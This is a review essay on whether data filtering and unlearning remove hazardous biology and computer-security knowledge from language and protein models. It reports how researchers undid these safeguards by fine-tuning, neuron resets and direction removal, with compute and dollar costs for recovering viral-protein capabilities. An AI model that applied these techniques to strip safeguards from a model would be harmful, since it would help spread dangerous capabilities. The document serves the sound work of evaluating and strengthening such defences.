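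凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, gives results for 23 unlearned models. Some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, when they had to choose a letter from A to D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. On this test, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

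The report describes two ways in which unlearning hid the answers. In some models, text about computer security acts as a trigger that scrambles the internal processing, much as others had described for RMU. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam worked this way. In models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the correct answer seems to form partway through the layers before the last layers suppress it. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO had made certain neurons that are active on all kinds of text 3 to 50 times as strong, and TAR had made them hundreds of times as strong. *Erase or Hide?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, independently describes "spurious unlearning neurons" that suppress knowledge without erasing it. It proposes a training penalty to prevent them and reports better resistance to retraining than earlier methods had.

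In one of the Anthropic experiments, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning was enough to put some suppressed answers back in first place in several models. Another experiment examined two other methods, K-FADE and CUT, which had shifted the model's activity on security questions in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction shared by all the questions can't contain a separate answer to each, so the answers must have been somewhere else in the model.

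Nine of the 23 models did not rank the correct answer first on most questions. Their methods may have removed more of the knowledge, or hidden it in a way that this test doesn't detect. A method that damages the whole model would also lower the result.

### The same fine-tuning on a filtered model

If filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, fine-tuning on harmless text should not bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their own models by fine-tuning them on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with the same settings they had used in their attack with text about biological threats. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training. The fine-tuning did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

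This is the most direct comparison available because the models had the same architecture and fine-tuning. In everyday use, a company could remove a model's circuit-breaking protection without noticing by fine-tuning it on the company's own documents, whereas removing a filtered model's protection would require training it on text about the forbidden subject.

Given Yoon's results, WikiText may not have been a hard enough test, since encyclopedia prose looks nothing like exam questions. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding multiple-choice documents to training, which partly resolves this doubt. A filtered model gained only about as much from them as an unfiltered one, so practice with the question format did not uncover a large store of hidden biology knowledge.

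Another test by O'Brien and colleagues shows why researchers need a model that never learned the subject. They searched for a change to the activations that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied it to other questions. The change was surprisingly effective at raising scores, even for filtered models, when the exam showed all the options together, but it failed when each answer was scored separately. They suspect that their search had found general tricks for multiple-choice exams. Researchers studying unlearning without a filtered model for comparison could easily have mistaken the higher scores for recovered knowledge.

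### How far newer methods have come

Supporters of suppression can reply that most of these failures involve older methods. Xiao and colleagues designed Minor Component Unlearning, which keeps the dominant directions of a model's activations out of the forget loss, specifically to survive relearning. To show why this should help, the team derived an estimate of how much of a change fine-tuning reverses:

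share reversed along a direction ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T).

Here σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps, and c is a positive constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change along one direction, the formula predicts that it reverses only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. In measurements on Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions and much less along the minor ones. The formula relies on a simplified, linear picture of training. It also implies that a hundred times as many steps would reverse 90% of the change along the minor direction too, although the team argues that an attacker's updates there would tend to cancel out.

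They ran Deeb and Roger's version of the relearning test, fine-tuning on 80% of the unlearned material and asking about the other 20%. Each cell in the table gives the score after unlearning, the score after fine-tuning and, in brackets, the share of lost accuracy that fine-tuning restored. The best version builds on MLP Breaking, a method related to circuit breaking. CIR stands for Collapse of Irrelevant Representations, the earlier technique.

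| Method | Computer security | Biology | Dates of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 (90%) | 26.7 → 49.8 (62%) | 33.0 → 64.3 (88%) |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 (94%) | 29.9 → 58.8 (85%) | 27.0 → 51.5 (59%) |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 (45%) | 22.1 → 29.7 (18%) | 32.7 → 39.4 (19%) |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor components | 25.9 → 31.6 (18%) | 22.8 → 26.4 (9%) | 25.9 → 30.9 (12%) |

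This is a large improvement on RMU, from which fine-tuning recovered between 62% and 90% of the lost accuracy. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. Biology is the fairest test of the new step, because the versions with and without it had similar scores before fine-tuning. The new step lowered the biology score after fine-tuning from 29.7% to 26.4%. It lowered the computer security score by more, from 37.2% to 31.6%, but the two versions' scores in that subject already differed before fine-tuning. The new step achieved little without CIR, since adding it to plain RMU reduced the share of lost accuracy recovered in computer security only from 90% to 87%.

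A control experiment supports the explanation in terms of dominant directions. When Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of random or middling directions instead, the final computer security score stayed at about 37%, the same as when they removed none. The new step also reduced recovery on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

A score of 26.4% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and with some settings the biology score after the attack was 25% or lower. On this test, the best version looks much like a model that never saw the data. But Xiao and colleagues do not report results for such a model, and the computer security score stayed more than six points above chance. They also left jailbreaks for future work. The probability test that exposed 14 of the 23 models in the Anthropic study would be a useful addition, since near-chance multiple-choice scores had made some of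 those models look safe.

Resistance to one attack often doesn't carry over to another. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the case for unlearning that removes information from llm* was troubled that TAR's resistance did not carry over between fine-tuning all of a model's weights and fine-tuning small adapters. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) finds that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against an attacker who has the weights, knows which method the developer used and adapts to it. It also finds that no standard evaluation reliably distinguishes suppression from real forgetting.

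Of the methods described so far, only those that rebuild much of the network have matched a model never trained on the data when the two were compared directly. Lee and colleagues' UNDO did so on small models at its strongest setting, but they had no such model to compare against for Gemma-2-2B. Nobody has yet shown that a quick round of unlearning on a finished model of commercial size leaves as little behind as never training on the text.

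## How much fine-tuning restores withheld knowledge?

A model trained on filtered data may have no hidden knowledge of the withheld subject to recover, but anyone with its weights can still teach it that subject. This takes relevant text, some computing power and enough skill to run a fine-tuning program. Researchers call fine-tuning adversarial when its purpose is to undo a safeguard. The clearest numbers come from three studies, one each on biological threats, medicine and viral proteins. Their results are largely compatible, but people have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

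### An attack with 305 million tokens

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on WMDP's collection of papers about biological threats. They made two passes through the papers, for a total of 305 million tokens in up to 10,000 steps. This is about 0.06% of the amount of text used in pretraining. They ran this attack four times, twice changing all the weights and twice training only small adapters. Mixing in Wikipedia text did not make the attack stronger.

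The test favoured the attacker in one way, because the exam questions came from the same body of papers. An attacker who collected their own papers would probably match the exam less closely.

The filtered models learned from the papers but were still "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end, according to a blog post about the study by O'Brien and colleagues. Before the attack, the filtered models scored 8 or 9 percentage points below the unfiltered one when the exam showed all the options, and 10 to 12 points below when it scored each answer separately. Their scores then rose, so they must have finished closer than that to the unfiltered model's original score. The attack stopped before they reached it, so it does not show how much text they would have needed to catch up.

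By contrast, a small amount of the same fine-tuning brought the circuit-broken model's score back to the unfiltered level. Researchers had undone most earlier safeguards within several hundred steps, and O'Brien's team used more steps than any published attack they reviewed. This is the basis for their claim that filtering is more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after training.

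The filtered models picked up some of the withheld knowledge when the team trained them on it, so some early descriptions overstated the results. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2025), Stephen Casper, who led the study with O'Brien, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". In the blog post, the team claims only that filtering resists tampering. They don't expect it to withstand an arbitrary amount of good data, but they hope it will be enough against people who have little data.

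### Catching up on medicine

Rathi and Radford trained each filtered model on PubMed papers until its loss on medical text matched that of an unfiltered model of the same size, and recorded how much text this took. They first searched for the learning rate (which sets how far each step moves the weights) that reached this match fastest, as a competent attacker would. Glarou and Jaggi later used the same measure to test DETER.

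For comparison, Rathi and Radford suppressed medical knowledge in unfiltered models with 1,000 steps of RMU and then fine-tuned those models in the same way. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, undoing loss masking took 3 times as many, and undoing token removal took 13 times as many. Before fine-tuning, RMU had seemed the strongest safeguard because its medical loss was 10.73, about three times as high as with token removal. Much of that loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

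The figure of 1.5 is surprisingly low. O'Brien's team also removed whole documents, and found an advantage of more than ten times over circuit breaking. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a weakly filtered model took about 6.5 times as many tokens to catch up as one treated with RMU. Several differences could explain this:

- Rathi and Radford set their document filter to balance missed documents against false alarms, and it left a good deal of medical text in the training data. O'Brien's team preferred to remove too much.
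- The post-hoc methods differed, as did the sizes of the models.
- O'Brien's team counted correct answers, while the other two teams measured loss.

How resistant filtering is compared with unlearning depends on the filter and on how the researcher measures recovery, so a tenfold advantage is not a general rule.

The results also show that a large compute slowdown can make little difference to an attacker. Measured by compute slowdown, token removal was over 200 times as effective as document filtering, but it lasted only about nine times as long under fine-tuning on medical papers (13 ÷ 1.5).

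### Viral proteins for less than 80 dollars

A protein is a chain of amino acids that can be written as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from millions of these strings by filling in hidden letters. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, whether a mutation will stop a protein from working. Developers typically release the models with open weights, and their usual safeguard is to filter viral sequences out of the training data.

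In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at UK AISI, published a test of how long that safeguard lasts. They trained five sizes of ESM-2, a widely used protein model design, on about 315 billion tokens each. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, which together made up 4.8% of the sequences. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 viral sequences they had withheld, for up to 1.31 billion tokens.

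The table shows the results for the strictest filter. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The prices assume that an H100, a high-end processor, costs $4 an hour and runs at about a third of its maximum speed. Some results are ranges because the team checked the models only at intervals.

| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins from filtering | Computing to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate price |
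|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.01 | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 0.02 | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.09 | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.16 | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 0.26 | 14–24 | $47–79 |

As models trained on unfiltered data grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became much better at ranking mutations in viral proteins by their effects. Over the same range of sizes, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much on viral proteins, but almost as much as the unfiltered models on other proteins.

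Even so, fine-tuning restored the largest model's performance for less than $80, the most expensive case the team found. The prices in the table are for a group of unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria, and other groups cost less. At 3 billion parameters, restoring the ability to predict the effects of mutations took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, which cost about $16 to $23.

Maiwald and colleagues also gave the 3-billion-parameter models further training on laboratory measurements of mutations, then tested them on viral proteins not included in that training. The recovered model scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered one on a correlation scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the filtered model scored 0.063 below the unfiltered one. Recovery made the 650-million-parameter models slightly worse on non-viral proteins. Their loss rose by 0.011 to 0.026, which is more than filtering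 had changed it but far less than the improvement on viral proteins.

Recovery took little fine-tuning partly because filtering had not removed much knowledge of many viruses. Under a slightly weaker filter, a single family, the retroviruses, accounted for about 77.5% of the rise in loss at the largest model size. The unfiltered models had also learned this family best. Filtering made almost no difference to performance on mutations in influenza's family. ESM-2 is relatively poor at viral proteins even without filtering, so a better model might lose more and take longer to recover. But recovery might also take less fine-tuning than the team found, because they tried only one type of attack, which changed all the weights. They also trained each model only once, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

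### Evo 2

The protein study filled a gap left by work on Evo 2, an open-weight model that reads and writes DNA. Its developers kept the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model on some of the missing genomes, which improved several capabilities that could be misused. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so, as Maiwald and colleagues point out, it is unclear whether the fine-tuning restored all or only part of what the filter had removed. Maiwald worked on both studies.

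Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested whether Evo 2 could learn about one virus from its relatives. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on viral sequences, leaving out one species, and measured how well the model predicted that species. Within 50 steps, it predicted the species about as well as it predicted harmless bacterial DNA of a type it had seen in pretraining. This took 0.72 hours on one H100, which costs about three dollars at the price used above.

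A model that predicts a virus as well as it predicts harmless DNA may still do better or worse on the virus than an unfiltered model would, because the harmless DNA may be harder or easier to predict. Even so, the result counts against narrow filters, since withholding one species protects very little if its close relatives remain available to an attacker.

Scale AI, which took part in this research, went further in a summary, saying that harmful knowledge may persist in a filtered model's hidden layers. If so, filtering would differ less from unlearning. However, quick learning does not prove that the knowledge was there before. Viruses share genes and genetic patterns with one another and with the organisms they infect, so training on billions of letters of other DNA makes any virus easier for a model to learn. The test with a held-out species shows that the model generalizes well after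 fine-tuning. Measuring how much of this knowledge the model had before fine-tuning would require a comparison with an unfiltered model or one trained with an even broader filter.

Maiwald and colleagues found limits to this generalization. When they filtered out only some virus families, the model's performance fell mainly on those families, which suggests that a model needs sequences from a family to perform well on it. The two findings are compatible because a family is much broader than the genus within which Evo 2 generalized. Proposals to restrict access to dangerous sequence data would therefore have to cover groups of related viruses, not just the most notorious species.

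### Why the verdicts differ

In all three comparisons with RMU or circuit breaking, a model trained on filtered data needed more fine-tuning to regain the capability, from 1.5 times as much to more than ten times as much. A developer choosing between filtering and unlearning therefore has good reason to prefer filtering if it can afford it.

Attacking a filtered model costs little compared with what an attacker can spend. Maiwald and colleagues estimated that one run of the attack by O'Brien's team, changing all the weights, takes about 10 processor-hours and costs about $50 at $5 per processor-hour. They based this on the team's use of two H200 processors for about 17 hours, which they took to be the total for all four runs.

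A rough check supports the estimate. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so one run needs

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or 13 exaFLOPs. At the speed assumed in the protein study, that is a little over 10 hours on one processor. Even if every run had taken the full 17 hours on both processors, the price would have been only $170.

O'Brien's filtered models were still behind when the run ended, so the fifty dollars paid for only a partial recovery. Maiwald and colleagues are therefore not quite right to describe it as the cost of recovering the lost performance. The cost of a full recovery is unknown, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to deter a determined group.

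O'Brien and colleagues do not dispute this. They write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more. The disagreement is mostly about which decision the evidence should inform. The comparison with unlearning helps a company decide whether filtering is worth its cost. To decide whether filtering alone makes it safe to publish a model's weights, the company needs to compare the cost of fine-tuning with an attacker's budget, and the case for filtering then depends on something other than the price of computing.

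### Is data the real obstacle?

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the obstacle for an attacker is data. They point out that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, about 4,000 times the estimated price of an attack run. They infer that a good fine-tuning set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a lot of expert help. WMDP is also a fairly harmless stand-in for truly dangerous material, which might require expertise that is harder to find.

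The $200,000 figure overstates what an attacker would have to pay, because it covers the exam as well as the training text. An attacker needs only the text, which in this case consisted of existing scientific papers. More generally, a filter can withhold only what the developer had collected, mostly from public sources. An attacker therefore has to find and sort existing text, which is much easier than producing it.

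Sorting can still be hard work, and data probably does cost more than computing when the subject is biological threats. If a usable collection cost a twentieth of what WMDP did, it would come to $10,000, or 200 times the price of the run. But a group with serious intentions may well be able to afford both, and it may not have to pay for both itself. Once one person has compiled a good collection, or fine-tuned a model on it, others can copy the result for almost nothing.

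The argument fails entirely for some subjects because the data is public. Viral protein sequences are in public databases, labeled by virus, so Maiwald and colleagues thought it reasonable to leave the cost of data out of their estimate. Rathi and Radford brought filtered models level with unfiltered ones by fine-tuning them on medical papers that anyone can download. Filtering works better for companies that keep their data private. If a firm filtered out its own source code, for instance, an outsider would have nothing to fine-tune on.

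The main unknown is how good the fine-tuning data must be. O'Brien's team used papers that experts had selected. They say researchers do not yet understand how an attack's success depends on the effort put into its data. If a rough keyword search produced text that worked half as well, data would hardly be an obstacle. Someone could test this on a harmless subject by fine-tuning the same filtered model on several datasets of decreasing quality, but none of these studies did so.

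Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that some people who might want to misuse a model do not yet have the skill to fine-tune one. But this protects every safeguard in the weights equally, so it is not a reason to prefer filtering.

### Do larger models resist longer?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, measured as a share of pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rises with model size, but they measured it as a share of a different quantity, so the two results need not conflict.

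Rathi and Radford trained each model on an amount of text suited to its size, so their largest model, with about 30 times as many parameters as the smallest, also read about 30 times as much text. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Suppose that, in both studies, a model 30 times as large needed ten times as many tokens to recover:

- In the medical study, the share would fall to a third of what it was, because pretraining had grown thirtyfold and recovery only tenfold.
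- In the protein study, the share would rise tenfold, because pretraining had not grown at all.

The two trends could therefore come from the same underlying behaviour. A larger model can take more computing to attack even when the share falls. In the example, attacking the larger model takes ten times as many tokens and 30 times as much computing per token, so it takes 300 times as much computing in total.

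Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens than smaller ones to recover withheld knowledge. They had expected the opposite, since large models tend to learn more from each example. The larger models did improve faster per step, but not by enough to make up for how much further behind filtering had put them.

The evidence for a rising share is weaker above 650 million parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model uses 4.1 times as much compute per token as the 650-million-parameter model. Its recovery took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, equivalent to 3.4 to 5.9 exaFLOPs at the smaller model's rate per token, while the smaller model's recovery took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs. These ranges overlap, so the larger model may have needed more tokens, fewer or about the same number. The share clearly rose between 35 million and 650 million parameters, but it may have levelled off after that.

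Any forecast for commercial models depends heavily on whether the number of tokens needed keeps rising with model size. If it stopped rising at 3 billion parameters, the cost would grow only in proportion to size, and restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. If it rose tenfold between 3 billion and 300 billion parameters, the cost would be $50,000 to $80,000. Maiwald and colleagues say that the cost could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The higher cost would stop an amateur but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Both estimates come from extrapolating a trend in small protein models a hundredfold in size.

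Filtering's lead over unlearning also grows with model size. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the share of pretraining needed to undo RMU fell faster with size than the share needed to undo any of the filters. If this trend continues, filtering's advantage over RMU will keep growing as models get larger, whatever happens to the total amount of training an attack requires.

### What each measure leaves out

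O'Brien's team fixed the amount of fine-tuning and then gave the models an exam. This method comes closest to measuring whether a model has useful knowledge, but it shows little about how much more fine-tuning an attacker would need. The result also depends on whether the unfiltered model used for comparison has been fine-tuned, because fine-tuning improves that model too. Maiwald and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins. The filtered model closed 63% of its gap on viral mutations relative to the unfiltered model before that training, but only about a fifth relative to an unfiltered model that had received the same training.

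Counting the tokens needed to match an unfiltered model's loss avoids the arbitrary stopping point. But loss also falls as a model adapts to the style of the text, so a filtered model may match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers before it can answer a patient's question equally well. Rathi and Radford tested their largest filtered models on medical exams before the attack, but measured recovery only by loss. Expressing the tokens as a share of pretraining makes models easier to compare, but doesn't show how many dollars the attack costs.

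A dollar price is the easiest measure to understand, but it goes out of date the fastest. The $50 and $79 figures cover a single successful run by people who already had the expertise. They exclude the cost of the data, the failed attempts and the search for good settings. Rathi and Radford, for example, tried a range of learning rates at every model size. But an attacker may not need the full run. The 650-million-parameter protein model had matched the unfiltered one on viruses that infect humans by the first check, which took at most 0.6 exaFLOPs, or about two dollars.

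All of these measures also count recovery as complete when the filtered model matches the unfiltered version of the same model. In the experiments, that was a low standard. O'Brien's unfiltered model scored only 43% on the exam, so a filtered model that matched it would still know very little about biological threats. With a much more capable model, an attacker might get dangerous help long before recovering everything the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to the ability to cause harm, so nobody can say how much of the removed knowledge an attacker would need to recover.

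## Can a model infer or look up what was withheld?

Fine-tuning a filtered model on the missing text is the most direct way to restore a capability, but sceptics of filtering expect it to return by other routes. Some of the text gets past the filter. The model may also infer missing facts from the remaining text, read them in a prompt or with a search tool, or learn the skill by practising it. Researchers have shown clearly that a filtered model can use what it reads. There is much less evidence that it can regain a dangerous capability through inference or practice.

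### Text that gets past the filter

The oldest example is GPT-2, a 2019 model that learned some French even though OpenAI had deliberately removed non-English web pages from its training text. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in the roughly 40 gigabytes that remained, or 0.025%. Researchers training translation systems on unpaired text at the time commonly used about 500 times as much French.

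OpenAI scored GPT-2's translations with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how closely the wording matches a human translation. The model scored 11.5 from French into English, while the best system at the time trained without paired translations scored 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary.

Translating French into English relies mostly on good English, which GPT-2 had, plus a rough idea of what the French words mean. But writing French requires the knowledge of French that was withheld, and GPT-2 was close to useless at it. French is also an easy language to learn from small amounts of text, because it shares an alphabet and thousands of words with English.

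Filters that sort text by date also let some later facts through. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The team ran a classifier over the documents to catch words and phrases from later periods, but an earlier, smaller version could still name the president of the United States in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version can give a few facts about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through misdated documents, or through modern introductions and footnotes in old books. The team also found that transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into old pages.

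A better classifier would catch more of this, but it would still miss text that improves a skill without mentioning the subject. Researchers can estimate a text's effect on a model with influence functions, which approximate how the model's output would change if that text had been given slightly more weight in training. Rathi and Radford cite work in which this influence varied substantially between tokens in the same document.

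A car repair manual might explain how to list the possible causes of a rattle and rule them out one at a time. A model could use the same procedure to diagnose an illness, even though the manual contains nothing medical. Removing all such text would make the model worse at reasoning in general. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering text by its estimated influence on a skill instead of by subject. This would presumably require a model that already has the skill, since the influence couldn't be measured without one.

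### Inferring facts from scattered clues

A filter might remove every statement of a fact and still leave evidence for it in many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can put such evidence together, an ability they call inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is inductive because the model generalizes from many observations, and out of context because those observations appear in training, not in the prompt.

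In one task, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place identified only by a code, such as "City 50337" for Paris. No single training example reveals which city it is. One example gives its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km, which places it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. Its distance from another city gives a second circle, which typically crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right.

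The team hid five cities in this way and gave the model 5,045 examples about each, some of which gave compass directions. They left out known cities within 2,000 km of the hidden one so the model could not copy a neighbour's location. They also added noise to the distances so they would not exactly match any the model had memorised.

They then asked the model about each hidden city without giving it any distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. Across ten fine-tuned copies, the model named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose a common local food from a list whose wrong answers came from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57%.

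In another task, the model was given only the inputs and outputs of 19 simple mathematical functions, each with a meaningless name. It could then write out the definitions of most of the simpler ones, including functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, whose definitions it was unlikely to have seen before. It was much worse at combining what it had inferred, beating the baseline by only 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another. This weakness matters for dangerous capabilities because they usually depend on combining many pieces of knowledge.

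The city task also gave the model an advantage that a filtered model would lack. GPT-3.5 had read about Paris before fine-tuning, so it only had to learn that a new label referred to a familiar place. If a filter had removed every mention of Paris, the model might still have predicted the distances, but it could not have named the city or its food. The functions with unusual constants are a better analogy for filtering, although the model built those too from arithmetic it already knew. A narrow filter that removes only the most sensitive facts therefore leaves a model more to infer from than one that removes the whole subject.

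The fine-tuning text consisted entirely of clues, whereas in real pretraining text they are scattered among irrelevant documents. Treutlein and colleagues concluded in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were given, and current models are far more capable than either, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

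Later research has found related kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to choose the riskier of two options. The models could then describe themselves as risky, though nobody had trained them to say so. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses evidence that models absorb more from sources that proved reliable during training than from unreliable ones, and suggests that the models infer which sources to trust. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they do not directly show what a model would infer from filtered pretraining data.

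The filtering experiments provide some evidence that models of the size used cannot easily infer what was withheld. O'Brien and colleagues left most ordinary biology in their training text, and Rathi and Radford left in almost all of it. If the filtered models could easily have inferred the rest, they should have scored well above chance. Most scored close to chance, at least on the tests whose answers were hardest to guess.

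In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning tests of two kinds of token filtering, undoing token removal took about four times as much medical text as undoing loss masking, which leaves the medical words visible to the model. Models trained with loss masking may therefore have learned something from words they read but were never trained to predict.

### Models that stop at a date

Researchers can train a model only on old text and test whether it can infer later discoveries. They first have to establish that its training data contains no later text. To do this, they usually measure how well the model predicts descriptions of events with known dates, using its loss per byte of text.

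Levine and colleagues measured surprise on nearly 5,000 short descriptions from a *New York Times* feature on historical events. Surprise rose for events after the 1930 cut-off, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, with surprise rising in several historical models at around their own cut-off dates. The same study also asked the models about the events, and warns that even a correct answer about an early event may come from a modern book accidentally included in the training text.

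However, rising surprise at later text is weak evidence of a clean cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese trained on text from before 1840 and tests it on histories that later scholars compiled year by year. The model's surprise rose for later years, but so did that of other models of older text, including one whose training data contained the history used in the test.

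Levine and colleagues propose asking such models for inventions that came soon after their cut-off, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asking whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They report no results on these, but they have tried an easier test. Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so they gave their models a standard Python programming test, with a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples.

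Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two numbers, or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and the model wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better. The old-text models improved slowly but steadily as the team used more computing power to train them.

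Some of the difference probably comes from poor transcription. In the team's experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from text produced by conventional scanning software as from text transcribed by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The models also learned from the prompt what little Python they could use, so the test measures how well they read the prompt as much as how well they infer.

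Historians who want a model free of modern ideas face the same choice as developers who want one free of dangerous knowledge. According to *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), prompting modern models to write like people of the past gave unconvincing results. Pretraining only on period text was the one method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism", although the resulting small model was less fluent. The leaks into talkie show that this guarantee depends on dating the documents correctly.

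### Reading the missing text in a prompt

A user can paste a document into the prompt, or a search tool can fetch one. O'Brien and colleagues tested the effect of supplying a document, using the 1,000 questions that Claude had written from paper abstracts. They had asked Claude for questions that an expert could answer from memory, but that anyone else would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well with the abstract in the prompt, as did the unfiltered one.

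This result is unsurprising, because filtering removes knowledge of a subject and leaves the ability to read. The reading was also easy, because a short passage contained the answer. Following a long technical procedure would require terms and background that the procedure does not explain. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models medical questions, the models repeated medical words but almost always misused them. A more capable model with a search tool could look up each unfamiliar term, so this obstacle would probably shrink as models improve.

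Circuit breaking blocked models from using withheld information supplied in the prompt, because it also scrambles their activity on forbidden text there. Filtered models with circuit breaking tended to get the questions wrong even when the prompt contained the answer. The drawback is that a vaccine researcher who pasted in a paper on the same subject would probably get poor answers too.

The combination was more robust than filtering alone, both when the prompt included solved examples and when the team searched for changes to the model's activations that would draw out correct answers. It may also have slightly increased resistance to fine-tuning.

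But no defence that O'Brien and colleagues tried survived fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the passage. Their other results explain why. A little fine-tuning disables circuit breaking, even when the text is harmless, and the passage then supplies the knowledge that the filter removed. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore helps most against people who can only type prompts, because anyone who has the weights can defeat the two defences one after the other.

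How much harm this does is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little. This is a good argument about single facts, but it is weaker for a model that can read hundreds of papers, reconcile them and explain them to a beginner, because this is much of what an expert would contribute.

A company that keeps its weights private can benefit from a model's ability to use information it reads. The company could keep sensitive material in a separate database and let the model search it only for trusted users. Serving vetted virologists this way would cost less than training a second version of the model for them.

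### Learning the skill by practice

Companies now train models extensively by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This kind of learning doesn't require text that explains how to do the task, so filtering out all such text would not prevent it.

The model has to succeed occasionally, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. If it succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over a thousand attempts, a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries on average has a 63% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds once in a million has about a 0.1% chance. Withholding text can therefore slow learning from rewards considerably if it makes early successes rare enough. The old-text models that solved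 a few Python problems within 100 attempts already succeeded often enough that rewards could start to work.

The danger also depends on how easily a computer can check the result. A program can tell within seconds whether another program runs or whether an attack on a test system worked, but checking a laboratory procedure requires a laboratory. Filtering is therefore probably more vulnerable to this route in computer security than in virology. A developer might accidentally restore a withheld security skill while rewarding a model for finding bugs in ordinary software.

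There is little measured evidence. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to follow instructions without using modern conversations as examples. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. But the judge's preferences alone were enough to give the smaller version of talkie a modern habit of answering in numbered lists like those in popular web articles.

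Judging which of two answers is better teaches a model habits more easily than facts. Each judgement carries at most one bit of information, so teaching a model an arbitrary list of dates would take a great many of them. A skill that the model can improve by trial and error needs less outside information.

Both O'Brien et al. and Rathi and Radford restored withheld capabilities by training on the missing text, but neither team tried using rewards. To test that directly, researchers could train two models that are identical except that one's training text excludes computer security, reward both for finding flaws in programs, and count how many attempts the filtered model needs to catch up.

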